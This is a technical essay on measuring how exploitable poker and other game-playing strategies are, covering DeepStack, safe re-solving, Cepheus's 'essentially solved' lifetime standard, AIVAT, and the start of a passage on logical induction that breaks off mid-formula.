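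The results leave plenty of room for smaller flaws in DeepStack. With only pot-sized and all-in bets, LBR lost 383 mbb/g to DeepStack, and it fell 626 mbb/g short of a best response against the bot with unmerged hands. If it fell equally short against DeepStack, a best response with those bets would win about 240 mbb/g (−383 + 626). Nobody knows the real shortfall. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier bots or finding its flaws takes a more sophisticated search.

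Professionals did not find such flaws either. DeepStack won a luck-adjusted 486 ± 40 mbb/g against 33 of them over 44,852 hands. Of the 11 who finished their 3,000 hands, the most successful lost 70 ± 119 mbb/g. But 3,000 hands give a player little time to learn an opponent's strategy, and Polaris had beaten professionals at limit hold'em even though it was exploitable for 235 mbb/g.

### A bot that LBR loses to heavily

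The no-limit bot that Kubíček and colleagues trained in 2026 does not search during play. A neural network chooses whether to fold, call, go all-in or make some other bet, and draws the size of that bet from a mixture of five bell curves. After four days of training, the bot won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/g over 900,000 hands against the current Slumbot, so the two are about level.

LBR scored −1,622.7 ± 158.9 against it. LBR checked or called in the first two rounds and could then bet the pot or go all-in, the same setting in which it had won 4,020 mbb/g from the 2016 Slumbot. Kubíček and colleagues give no unit for the −1,622.7 figure, but it is presumably also in mbb/g.

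The new bot played a later, improved version of Slumbot, and LBR's 2016 result may be weak evidence about that version. The two results therefore don't establish that bots that are level in direct play can be more than 5,600 mbb/g apart against LBR.

LBR's heavy loss to the new bot also does not show that the bot is less exploitable than DeepStack, which won only 383 mbb/g from LBR in this setting. The size of the loss depends on how much a bot wins from LBR's mistakes, and a strategy can win heavily against one opponent while losing heavily to another. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws paper beats an opponent who always throws rock but loses to one who always throws scissors.

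LBR used only two bet sizes. The bot with unmerged hands beat LBR at the same two sizes but lost heavily when LBR used other sizes. The new bot can respond to any size without translation, but its network may have learned some responses badly. In early training runs, its results against Slumbot declined because training had stopped exploring certain bets and the bot got worse at responding to them. Kubíček and colleagues dealt with this partly by making the bot choose its type of action at random 1% of the time during training. LBR with 56 bets would be a natural test of whether that was enough, but they report no such result.

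### The guarantee of safe re-solving

Re-solving part of a game can make a strategy much worse, even when the solver makes no errors. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a coin game. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads two thirds of the time, and player 1 earns 2/3 on average.

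Suppose player 1 recomputes her strategy assuming that player 2 follows his equilibrium strategy. Heads earns her 2/3 on average. Tails earns 2 one third of the time, which also averages 2/3. Every strategy earns the same under this assumption, so the solver may return the strategy of always showing heads. She then earns 0 against an opponent who always shows tails, so her exploitability is 2/3.

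Safe re-solving prevents this by starting from a complete strategy, called a *blueprint*, and letting the opponent take what he could have earned against it instead of playing on. DeepStack's list of amounts serves the same purpose. If the blueprint shows heads half the time, player 2 loses 1/2 on average by showing heads and 1 by showing tails. A new strategy must make him lose at least that much in each case. The first condition requires player 1 to show heads at least half the time, and the second requires her to show heads at most half the time, so only the blueprint is acceptable. Its exploitability is 1/6, because the worst opponent holds her to an average of 1/2 instead of the 2/3 she would get at equilibrium. Re-solving doesn't increase her exploitability here, but its conditions exclude the equilibrium strategy.

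The general theorem is that

$$\varepsilon(\text{re-solved strategy}) \le \varepsilon(\text{blueprint}),$$

provided the solver finds an exact equilibrium of the modified small game and the listed amounts are exact best-response values. In larger games, re-solving often improves on the blueprint too. But the theorem gives a number only to someone who already knows how exploitable the blueprint is, and in no-limit hold'em nobody does.

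The exactness conditions matter in practice. Kubicek and colleagues re-solve with reinforcement learning and measured the effect exactly in Leduc poker, a five-card version of Goofspiel and a tiny version of Battleship. All their methods improved highly exploitable blueprints. But safe re-solving seemed to raise exploitability slightly with the strongest blueprints in Leduc and Goofspiel, which they suspect happened because training stopped too early and its estimates were noisy. In larger games they report only match results, including a win rate of over 80% in Battleship against an opponent that did no extra training during play.

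They also prove a bound for training that penalises any move away from a fixed reference strategy. If the reference strategy has exploitability $\varepsilon$, the penalty has weight $\eta$ and $R$ measures the size of the payoffs, the new strategy's exploitability is at most

$$\varepsilon + R\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\eta}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $R = 1$, the bound is about 0.46, so it allows a nearly perfect strategy to become 46 times as exploitable. It too requires knowing the exploitability of the starting point.

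### DeepStack's bound in numbers

Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't depend on a blueprint. If the solver runs $T$ rounds of CFR each time and the value estimates are off by at most $e$, then after $d$ re-solves the exploitability is at most

$$\frac{(d+1)k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,e.$$

In the proof, the constant $k$ is the product of the payoff range, the number of information sets in the lookahead, and the square root of the number of actions. The constant $j$ is the number of separate subgames beyond the lookahead.

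With realistic values, this bound is useless as a safety guarantee. With stacks of 200 big blinds, payoffs range from −200 to +200 big blinds. Before any public cards appear there are 169 strategically distinct hands, so even a lookahead with a single decision has 169 information sets. With five actions, $k$ is about $400 \cdot 169 \cdot \sqrt5$, or 151,000 big blinds. DeepStack runs about 1,000 rounds of CFR, which gives $k/\sqrt{T} \approx 4{,}800$ big blinds per hand, although no player can lose more than 200. Reducing $k/\sqrt{T}$ to 50 mbb/g would take about nine trillion rounds, even ignoring the factor $d+1$ and the neural network's errors.

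CFR usually converges much faster than its worst-case bound, so the real exploitability is far lower. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the method approaches equilibrium as the solver and the network improve, which the unsafe method in the coin game need not do. The theorem does not cover DeepStack as built, because its lookahead leaves out most bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

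### Certificates

A useful upper bound does not always require a pass through the whole game. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm developed *certificates*, which bound exploitability after exploring only part of the tree. Wherever exploration stopped, first assume the lowest payoff player 1 could possibly get, and let $L$ be the amount her strategy guarantees under that assumption. Then assume the highest possible payoff in all those places, and let $U$ be the value of the resulting game. The true payoffs lie in between, so her strategy really does guarantee at least $L$, and the true value $v^*$ is at most $U$. Therefore

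$$\varepsilon(\sigma_1) \le U - L.$$

A certificate can leave rare deals unexplored because their low probability limits their effect on its bounds. Suppose it skips a set of deals that come up once in 10,000 hands, whatever the players do. Payoffs on those deals can differ by at most 400 big blinds, so for an otherwise optimal strategy the gap between $U$ and $L$ is at most 0.04 big blinds, or 40 mbb/g.

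The opponent's choices are much harder to leave out. If the certificate skips a bet that he can make on his first turn, the pessimistic calculation counts that bet as winning player 1's whole stack, so he will make it every time. A certificate for no-limit hold'em would have to follow thousands of possible bets at one decision after another. It could stop early by having player 1 fold to the bets it doesn't follow, but then the opponent could win many pots just by making those bets.

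### Games small enough to check

Exact calculation avoids all these difficulties in games of intermediate size. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) provides fast programs for computing exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets. Leduc poker, the usual test game, has 936. One of the five is a version of Liar's Dice. The others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite edges of a board) in which players cannot see each other's moves.

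Their program stores each strategy as probabilities for the player's own sequences of moves, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full tree. It recalculates payoffs when needed instead of storing them. For the board games, computing a best response took less than 50 seconds on a 24-core machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. OpenSpiel, the standard software library, ran out of memory on the same machine.

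Rudolph and colleagues used these games to test a common belief about training. In games with hidden information, a learner that only plays against itself can cycle through strategies without converging, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had therefore built neural-network versions of methods with convergence guarantees, including CFR and methods that repeatedly train best responses, and had often treated PPO as a weak baseline.

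Over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two similar general-purpose algorithms generally ended with the lowest exploitability. Four specialised methods did not beat them in any of the five games, though two came close in some cases. Earlier studies could easily have missed this because they relied on tiny games or on matches. In these five games, matches happened to give much the same ranking as exploitability, perhaps because the gaps between the methods were so large.

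Rudolph and colleagues expected this outcome and tuned all the methods themselves, so they published every run and asked readers to scrutinise the tuning. They also tested only one version of each specialised method and stopped every run after 10 million steps. Their result makes it more plausible that Kubíček and colleagues' bot, which uses a relative of PPO, is close to equilibrium. But no-limit hold'em has more than $10^{150}$ times as many decision points as any of these games.

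In their Hex variant, unusually, beating one weak opponent can prove that a strategy is perfect. On a three-by-three board, Rudolph and colleagues found a first-player strategy that wins with probability exactly 1 against an opponent who moves at random. A random player has some chance of making any legal sequence of moves, so if any sequence could beat the strategy, the winning probability would be below 1. The strategy's exploitability is therefore zero. The probability has to be calculated exactly, since a thousand straight wins could still miss a rare losing line. The argument does not apply to poker, where even a perfect player loses many hands.

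### Bots with no fixed strategy

All these measurements assume that the bot has a single strategy. A program that works out its moves during play may not have one, because its choice in a situation can depend on earlier games. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can make a test's results misleading.

In their example, player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A coin flip that both players see then puts player 2 in situation A or B, where he also chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2 is safe as long as his probabilities of choosing heads in A and in B average one half. For instance, he can always choose heads in A and tails in B, or the reverse.

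A program called PlayCache plays as player 2. It shows heads in whichever of two situations, A or B, comes up first and tails in the other, and it stores each choice for reuse. A tester who asks about A and then B gets heads in A and tails in B, which is a perfect strategy. Asking in the other order gives tails in A and heads in B, which is also perfect. But PlayCache always shows heads in its first game, so an opponent who starts with heads is certain to win that game. After that he can only break even on average, so his average winnings over $k$ games are $1/k$ per game.

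If PlayCache lost its memory after every game, it would show heads every time and lose every game to an opponent who did the same. Heads in A and heads in B each belong to a perfect strategy, but the two together do not make one. Šustr and colleagues found the same problem in a real search method, Online Outcome Sampling (2015), whose designers had said that it approaches equilibrium as search time increases. At each decision it does approach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the same one. That would be enough in chess, but in two small games with hidden information, they found that the method could remain highly exploitable.

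They therefore define the worst case over repeated play. A program is *$(k,\varepsilon)$-sound* if, over any number of games that is $k$ or more, its expected average result against every opponent is at least as good as that of some fixed strategy with exploitability $\varepsilon$. The opponent may adapt from game to game. PlayCache is $(k,1/k)$-sound. For a program that always follows the same strategy, the definition reduces to ordinary exploitability.

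Checking soundness directly means computing a best response to the program over the whole series of games. Schmid points out that this one-player game grows exponentially with the length of the series, because the program may respond differently after every history. If a single game can play out in a million ways, two games can play out in a trillion. For a poker bot with a memory, this computation is even less feasible than an ordinary best response.

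LBR would also be unreliable against such a bot. It queries the bot's strategy for each of hundreds of possible hands, and as with PlayCache, those queries could change the bot's responses. DeepStack does not have this problem. It computes its strategy during play, but the computation is deterministic and its result does not depend on earlier hands, so LBR can query a fixed strategy.

The test-time learner of Kubicek and colleagues is a less obvious case. It also has no memory, because it resets its network after every game, but its training is random and produces a somewhat different strategy each time. To measure exploitability in small games, Kubicek and colleagues trained it at every decision point and merged the results into one strategy. An opponent in actual play does not know which of these strategies he is facing, so he is in effect playing against a random mixture of them. The mixture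 can be much less exploitable than the individual strategies, just as choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability is less exploitable than always choosing the same one. The average exploitability of the merged strategies is therefore an upper bound on the program's exploitability.

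## The lifetime-of-play standard behind "essentially solved"

Researchers can compute an exact best response to a strategy in limit hold'em, so they know how exploitable the strategy is. They still have to decide how small the exploitability must be before the game counts as solved. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues set the limit at a loss so small that a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal it.

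### Three ways to solve a game

The usual definitions of a solved game come from the computer scientist Victor Allis. Solving a game *ultra-weakly* means finding its value, the result of perfect play from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. For example, a short proof shows that the first player can always win Hex, but not which moves win on a large board. Solving a game *weakly* means finding a strategy for each player that achieves at least the value from the start, using a reasonable amount of computation. Researchers at the University of Alberta did this for checkers in 2007. Solving a game *strongly* means finding such a strategy for every legal position, including positions that arise only after a mistake.

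The strongest definition does not carry over to games with hidden cards, because a position partway through such a game may not have a single value. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player bets every king and a third of her jacks. In another, she always checks. In both, she loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per game. But once she has checked, her expected loss in the first equilibrium is 3/5 of a chip, because checking rules out the king. In the second it is still 1/18, because checking reveals nothing about her card.

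Weak solutions carry over to poker, but they need a tolerance. Checkers ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so a strategy either secures the draw or fails to. A poker strategy's result is an average over many hands and can fall short of the game's value by any amount. Some methods find an exact equilibrium, but their memory use grows with the square of the number of information sets, and limit hold'em has $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ of these even after merging hands that differ only in suit. CFR needs far less memory but only approaches an equilibrium. For example, it may stop at a bluffing frequency of 0.3334 when the correct frequency is one third.

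Bowling and colleagues therefore call a game *essentially weakly solved* when someone has a strategy whose exploitability is too small to distinguish statistically from zero in a human lifetime of play.

### Computing Cepheus

Cepheus came from CFR+, which differs from ordinary CFR mainly in how it treats actions that have done badly. Let $r_t(a)$ be the regret for action $a$ in round $t$ alone. CFR+ keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

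$$Q_t(a) = \max\bigl(Q_{t-1}(a) + r_t(a),\,0\bigr).$$

As in CFR, each action's next probability is proportional to its total. Suppose an action does one chip worse than the program's play in each of 100 rounds, then starts doing one chip better. Under ordinary CFR, its regret after the 100 bad rounds is −100, so the program will not try it for another hundred rounds, whereas under CFR+ its total is 0 and the program tries it again after one good round.

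CFR+ also updates the two players in turn, covers the whole game tree in every round instead of sampling parts of it, and gives later rounds more weight when it averages strategies. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proved that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. It also compared the two algorithms on ten random games in which each player had 1,000 choices. CFR took 510 rounds to reach an average exploitability of 0.001, and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 rounds, but CFR had not reached it after 10,000.

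Memory was the other obstacle, because storing the regrets and the strategy for limit hold'em takes 262 terabytes even at four bytes per number. Tammelin and colleagues rounded the numbers to integers and sorted the cards so that similar hands were next to each other. The program could then predict each value from earlier ones and store only the prediction errors, in compressed form. This reduced the requirement to 10.9 terabytes. Coarser rounding saves space but can stop the strategy from improving, so they tuned the rounding to let the run reach a target of 1 mbb/g on the disks they had. Four of the 11 rounding settings they tried on a smaller poker game did not reach that target within 2,000 rounds.

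The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 cores each. One machine handled the start of the game, and the others shared the rest, which was split into 110,565 subgames. After 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computation, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g.

The convergence theorem could not have established this figure. With payoffs between −24 and +24 big blinds and up to three actions at each decision, it guarantees only that neither player can gain more than about 58 trillion big blinds per hand by deviating. The theorem also covers only the average strategy, while Cepheus uses only the strategy from the last iteration. Bowling and colleagues computed an average too, but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

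Burch (2017), who helped create Cepheus, found that in smaller games the final strategy usually improves much more slowly than the average strategy. He also found that a bug had made the reported exploitability of Cepheus's average strategy wrong by about 10%, and wrote that the computation was too large to repeat. Neither finding undermines the 0.986 figure, because it comes from an exact best response to the final strategy, and that calculation does not depend on how the strategy was produced. Bowling and colleagues had checked the best-response program on small games and against independent calculations for simple limit hold'em strategies.

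The same calculation gives the value of the game to within 2 mbb/g. As the dealer, who posts the small blind, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g on average against any opponent. When Cepheus plays the other seat, no dealer can win more than 89.7 mbb/g on average against it. The game's value to the dealer lies between these figures, which proves that the dealer has an advantage, as players commonly believed. The difference between the figures is the sum of Cepheus's shortfalls in the two seats, and 0.986 is the average of those shortfalls.

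Players have long argued about whether to "limp", which means to call instead of raise as the dealer's first action. Cepheus limps only 0.06% of the time. It also almost never makes the last allowed raise in the first betting round, even with a pair of aces, although some strong players do so with many hands. Cepheus's strategy is only one near-equilibrium, and Bowling and colleagues caution that another might play differently.

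### Where the threshold comes from

Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays Cepheus at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes

$$n = 200 \cdot 12 \cdot 365 \cdot 70 = 61{,}320{,}000 \text{ hands}.$$

If this player wins $\varepsilon$ per hand on average and the standard deviation of a single hand is $s$, the lifetime total averages $\varepsilon n$ and has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt n$. A total of this many hands follows a normal distribution very closely, and a normal variable falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its average one time in 20. The player therefore has a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind if $\varepsilon n = 1.64\,s\sqrt n$, or

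$$\varepsilon = \frac{1.64\,s}{\sqrt n}.$$

In limit hold'em, $s$ is about 5 big blinds. The threshold is then $1.64 \cdot 5/\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}$, or about 1.05 mbb/g, which Bowling and colleagues round to 1. Cepheus's exploitability is just below this threshold.

The imagined opponent knows every probability in Cepheus's strategy, so he doesn't have to infer the strategy from the hands he sees. He plays an exact best response in every hand and is limited only in how many hands he can play. Tests with local best response or a trained exploiter limit the opponent's skill instead.

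But the standard allows a real loss, as long as it can't be reliably distinguished from bad luck. Over the full 70 years, the perfect opponent would win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus on average, with a standard deviation of about 39,000.

The tolerance therefore depends on how noisy the game is. In one no-limit experiment with stacks of 100 big blinds, the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand. The same formula would give a threshold of 2.7 mbb/g, so a no-limit strategy could lose more than twice as much as Cepheus and still meet the standard.

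### How much a lifetime would reveal

Under Bowling and colleagues' assumptions, the perfect opponent's expected total against Cepheus after 70 years is 1.54 standard deviations above zero. He therefore has about a 6% chance of being behind, slightly more than the one in 20 at the threshold. Bowling and colleagues do not give these figures themselves.

To show that he was winning, he could apply a standard one-sided test at the end, which would give a false positive 5% of the time if Cepheus were perfect. His total would have to be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero, which happens in about 46% of lifetimes. A lifetime of play is therefore slightly more likely to miss Cepheus's weakness than to detect it. If Cepheus's exploitability were exactly at the threshold, the chances would be even.

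Some descriptions of the result claim more than this. Bowling told the Press Herald that someone who played 60 million hands without a mistake still couldn't say with statistical confidence that they were better than Cepheus. In fact, such a player could say so in nearly half of lifetimes that long. Burch was more careful in Card Player, saying that a lifetime is too short for a player to be *likely* to tell the difference. If the standard required the test to miss the difference in nine lifetimes out of ten, a strategy's exploitability could be at most about 0.23 mbb/g, less than a quarter of Cepheus's.

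The threshold also depends on choices that have little to do with poker:

| Conditions | Threshold (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| 70 years of 12-hour days, as Bowling and colleagues assume | 1.05 |
| The same, with 99% confidence instead of 95% | 1.49 |
| A career of 40 years, with 250 eight-hour days a year | 2.05 |
| The original 70 years, with a third of the standard deviation | 0.35 |
| A thousand of the original lifetimes, pooled | 0.033 |

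Making the test stricter about false alarms raises the threshold, which makes the game easier to call solved. Assuming a more realistic career has the same effect. Under the first row's assumptions, Cepheus passes by only 6%.

The "lifetime" in the standard is one person's playing time at a human pace, so it places no real limit on a large group or a computer. A thousand people who all played the best response and pooled their results would reach 61 million hands in 26 days. A program playing 1,000 hands a second would need 17 hours.

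### Removing luck from the results

An observer can also learn more from each hand. The simplest method is duplicate play, in which the same cards are dealt twice with the seats swapped. Cepheus and the older Alberta programs used it in their matches. One person can't do this alone because he would recognise the cards, but two partners at separate tables can, and so can a program that keeps no memory between hands.

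Those matches show roughly how much duplicate play helps in limit hold'em. Two million ordinary hands would leave a margin of error of about 6.9 mbb/g, while Bowling and colleagues report margins between 2.4 and 3.0 mbb/g for duplicate matches of that length. If duplicate play reduced the margin as much for a best response to Cepheus, the lifetime threshold would fall to between 0.36 and 0.45 mbb/g, and Cepheus would not meet it.

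AIVAT, the "action-informed value assessment tool", removes more of the luck by using the known strategy of at least one player. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, start from an estimate $u$ of how good each situation is for the player under evaluation. Whenever a card arrives, they add a correction to the result of the hand:

$$\text{correction} = \mathbb{E}[u] - u(\text{what happened}).$$

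Suppose a card that comes one time in four should leave the player 3 big blinds ahead, and any other card should leave her 1 behind. The average of these estimates is 0, so the correction subtracts 3 big blinds from her result if the good card comes and adds 1 if it doesn't. Over many hands the corrections average zero, because $\tfrac14(-3) + \tfrac34(1) = 0$. This remains true even if the estimates of 3 and −1 are wrong. Bad estimates remove less of the luck, or even add noise, but they don't favour either player.

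An earlier method, MIVAT, corrects only for the cards. AIVAT also corrects for a known player's random choices, such as when a bot that is supposed to bluff one time in three happens to bluff less often during a match. It also averages each result over every hand the bot could have held, as Lisý and Bowling did in their LBR tests. This can be done without knowing the opponent's strategy, because his actions can't have depended on cards he never saw.

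Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit hold'em in which a weak bot played itself. The standard deviation fell from 13 big blinds per hand to 4, a reduction of 68%, even though the estimates came from a crude abstraction that did not distinguish between most hands. MIVAT alone reduced it by 18%. With a threefold reduction in the standard deviation, about a tenth as many hands are enough, and Provost and colleagues rely on this in their benchmark. According to Schmid, AIVAT worked even better with DeepStack's estimates.

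If AIVAT also cut the standard deviation to a third in limit hold'em, the lifetime threshold would be about 0.35 mbb/g. Cepheus's exploitability is nearly three times that, so the perfect opponent would detect his advantage in more than 99% of lifetimes. Nine years of play would give him about the same chance of detecting it as he would have in 70 years at Bowling and colleagues' threshold.

The threefold figure comes from no-limit, so it may not hold exactly in limit. But *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) cites separate evidence that MIVAT, which can be used without knowing either player's strategy, reduces luck in two-player limit hold'em by up to about 62%. A reduction that large would by itself lower the threshold to about 0.40.

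Kim and Sandholm also describe a way to misuse these methods. AIVAT is fair only if the analyst fixes the estimates before seeing the results. They took 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and its human opponents, and then chose estimates to suit the conclusion they wanted. With one choice, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, although one player's winnings in poker are always another's losses. With other choices, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance that any given player had won or had lost. Someone testing Cepheus could avoid this problem by taking the estimates from its own solution, which existed before the test hands.

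Those estimates would probably also be very good. In Leduc poker, where Burch and colleagues had near-perfect values, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when equilibrium strategies played each other. The values fitted less well against an opponent who called or raised at random, and the reduction was between 48% and 75%. A best response to Cepheus may play quite differently from Cepheus, so the reduction when the two play each other could be well below 99.8%.

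With perfect estimates and both strategies known, every hand's adjusted result would equal the exploiter's expected winnings. One hand would then be enough to measure Cepheus's exploitability, but producing those estimates would already have required calculating it.

### What the standard is for

Bowling and colleagues could reasonably reply that their standard concerns what a person could learn by winning and losing chips in ordinary play. A best-response calculation shows directly whether Cepheus is exploitable, and they published the result, so nobody needs to play 61 million hands to find out. The lifetime argument only explains why a loss of 0.986 mbb/g is small enough to ignore in practice. Tuomas Sandholm, whose group builds rival poker programs, accepted the term "essentially solved" in comments reported in Motherboard's *This Robot Is the Best Limit Texas Holdem Player in the World*.

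The reply is convincing for limit hold'em because the exact figure is available. Readers who consider a lifetime too short, or want to allow for AIVAT, can compare 0.986 with their own threshold. They can also check the figure independently, since the code is public as the Computer Poker Research Group's *CFR+*, but regenerating the strategy would take hundreds of core-years. The standard cannot yet be applied to no-limit hold'em because nobody can calculate the loss to compare with the threshold.

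With more computing time, the strategy could probably have met a stricter threshold. Burch found that over the final nine tenths of the run, the exploitability of the last-round strategy fell roughly in proportion to $T^{-1.48}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. If that trend continued, twice as many rounds would reduce exploitability to about 0.35 mbb/g, low enough to meet the threshold with a threefold AIVAT reduction. Ten times as many, or almost two years on the same machines, would reduce it to 0.033, the threshold for a thousand pooled lifetimes. The rounding that made the strategy fit on disk might have stopped the improvement before then.

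Nobody appears to have published a less exploitable solution since. The 2017 version of Bowling and colleagues' paper still gives 0.986.

### Cepheus against human visitors

After the announcement in January 2015, Bowling and colleagues let anyone play Cepheus on a website. Over about two years, visitors using 39,564 different names played 3,564,094 hands, about 6% of the imagined lifetime. Cepheus won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g.

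Many of these visitors were probably not serious opponents, since only 7,878 of the names completed a match of 100 hands. To find out how Cepheus did against better players, Bowling and colleagues kept the 821 names with at least 500 hands and split each one's hands into two sets. They used the first set to rank the players and the second to measure their losses. Using the same hands for both would have put the luckiest players at the top and made them look stronger than they were.

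| Players, by rank | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 225 |
| Second fifth | 195 |
| Middle fifth | 119 |
| Fourth fifth | 106 |
| Top fifth | 87 |

Even the top fifth lost more than 50 mbb/g, the rate at which a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. They also lost more than any of the older Alberta programs lost to Cepheus.

These results provide a lot of information about the visitors but very little about Cepheus's worst case. Cepheus won because the visitors made mistakes, and a much more exploitable program could have beaten them too, as Polaris beat professionals. The margin of error in the overall result, 5.2 mbb/g, is also more than five times what a perfect opponent could win. Even if a few visitors had played the best response, their winnings would have been hidden by everyone else's losses.

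## Logical induction: beliefs that no polynomial-time trader can exploit

Bowling and colleagues imagined an opponent for Cepheus who has unlimited skill but can play only a limited number of hands. Logical induction instead limits the computing time of the opponent, a trader who bets against someone's beliefs about mathematics. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) defined when such beliefs are unexploitable and proved that a computer program can produce beliefs that meet the definition.

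### Uncertainty about mathematics

A person who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of π might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being a 7, but the laws of probability do not allow this. They require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit too.

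The usual betting argument for the laws of probability has the same problem. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's beliefs should never allow one. But a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book from a single mathematical fact that the other person doesn't know, so only someone who knew all of mathematics would be safe. Suppose someone will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can gain 90 cents by buying the ticket if the digit is a 7, or 10 cents by selling the ticket if it isn't.

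Computer programs also face this kind of uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads another program's source code and needs to estimate, before it has found a proof either way, whether the other program will cooperate.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement. A reasoner may lose some bets to better-informed opponents, but no efficient betting method can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

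### Theorems, prices and traders

The reasoner learns mathematics from a *deductive process*, a program that outputs a growing list of theorems. $D_n$ is the finite list on day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

Every day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a belief of 75%. The reasoner has to buy or sell shares at the prices it sets. The price of the sentence $\phi$ on day $n$ is written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$. A program must be able to compute all the prices, but there is no limit on its running time.

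A *trader* is a program that produces an order for each day. It runs in *polynomial time* if it takes at most $p(n)$ steps on day $n$, for some fixed polynomial $p$. If $p(n) = n^3$, for example, the trader can take up to 1,000 steps on day 10 and a billion on day 1,000.

The order is a formula that turns prices into numbers of shares. It can combine today's and earlier prices with rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and the function $1/\max(1,x)$. One such formula is $10\cdot\max(0,\,0.5-p)$, where $p$ is today's price of a sentence in dollars. It buys two shares at 30 cents, one at 40 cents and none at 50 cents or more.

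Every formula of this kind is continuous, so a tiny change in price cannot make a trader switch from buying to selling. Without this rule, some sentences would have no safe price. One example is the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would win every time, because the sentence is true at 49 cents and false at 50. If a continuous order buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there is a price in between at which the trader does nothing. For sentences like this one, a logical inductor's prices end up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side they are on.

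### What counts as exploitation

Many sentences stay undecided for a long time, and some forever, so a trader's shares have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every assignment of "true" and "false" that still looks possible. Such an assignment, $W$, has to make everything in $D_n$ true and respect the words "and", "or" and "not". It need not make mathematical sense otherwise. It may count both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" as true until the published theorems rule that out. Let $\mathcal{W}_n$ be the set of assignments allowed on day $n$, and let $T_i$ be the trade made on day $i$, including the cash paid or received. A trader *exploits* the prices if the set

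$$\Bigl\{\,W(T_1+\dots+T_n)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W\in\mathcal{W}_n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The set contains every possible value of the trader's net worth on every day.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader's lowest possible net worth is −9.50 dollars, on day 19. From day 20 onwards, each share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader exploits the market, gaining $n/2$ dollars by day $n$.

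If the trader does the same with a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, its net worth after $n$ days is $n/2$ dollars under some assignments and $-n/2$ under others. This isn't exploitation, because the possible loss has no limit. A trader that buys one share of a sentence for 10 cents just before the sentence's proof appears doesn't exploit the prices either, since it gains 90 cents only once.

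A trader can make a sure profit even if the sentences it holds shares in are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares in $\phi$ at 20 cents each and ten in $\psi$ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. Once the deductive process publishes "$\phi$ or $\psi$", at least one of the two is true under every allowed assignment, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars.

Under the *logical induction criterion*, a sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

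### Why prices settle down

Suppose the price of some sentence swings forever between 30 and 60 cents. A trader buys one share whenever the price is 30 cents and it owns none, then sells the share at 60. It gains 30 cents per cycle, so after $k$ complete cycles it has $0.3k$ dollars in cash. If it then buys another share, its net worth is at least $0.3k-0.3$ dollars, even if the share turns out to be worthless. Its net worth never falls below −30 cents and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the prices.

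Limiting the holding to one share is essential. Suppose a trader bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. It would gain 3 dollars and then 30, but the third purchase would cost 300, so its net worth would be −267 dollars if those shares turned out to be worthless. Each later cycle would put about ten times as much at risk. Every completed cycle makes a profit, but the possible losses have no limit, so the definition does not count this as exploitation.

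The trader also has to act continuously. If it owns $H$ shares, where $H$ is between 0 and 1, it can place the order

$$(1-H)\,b(p) - H\,s(p).$$

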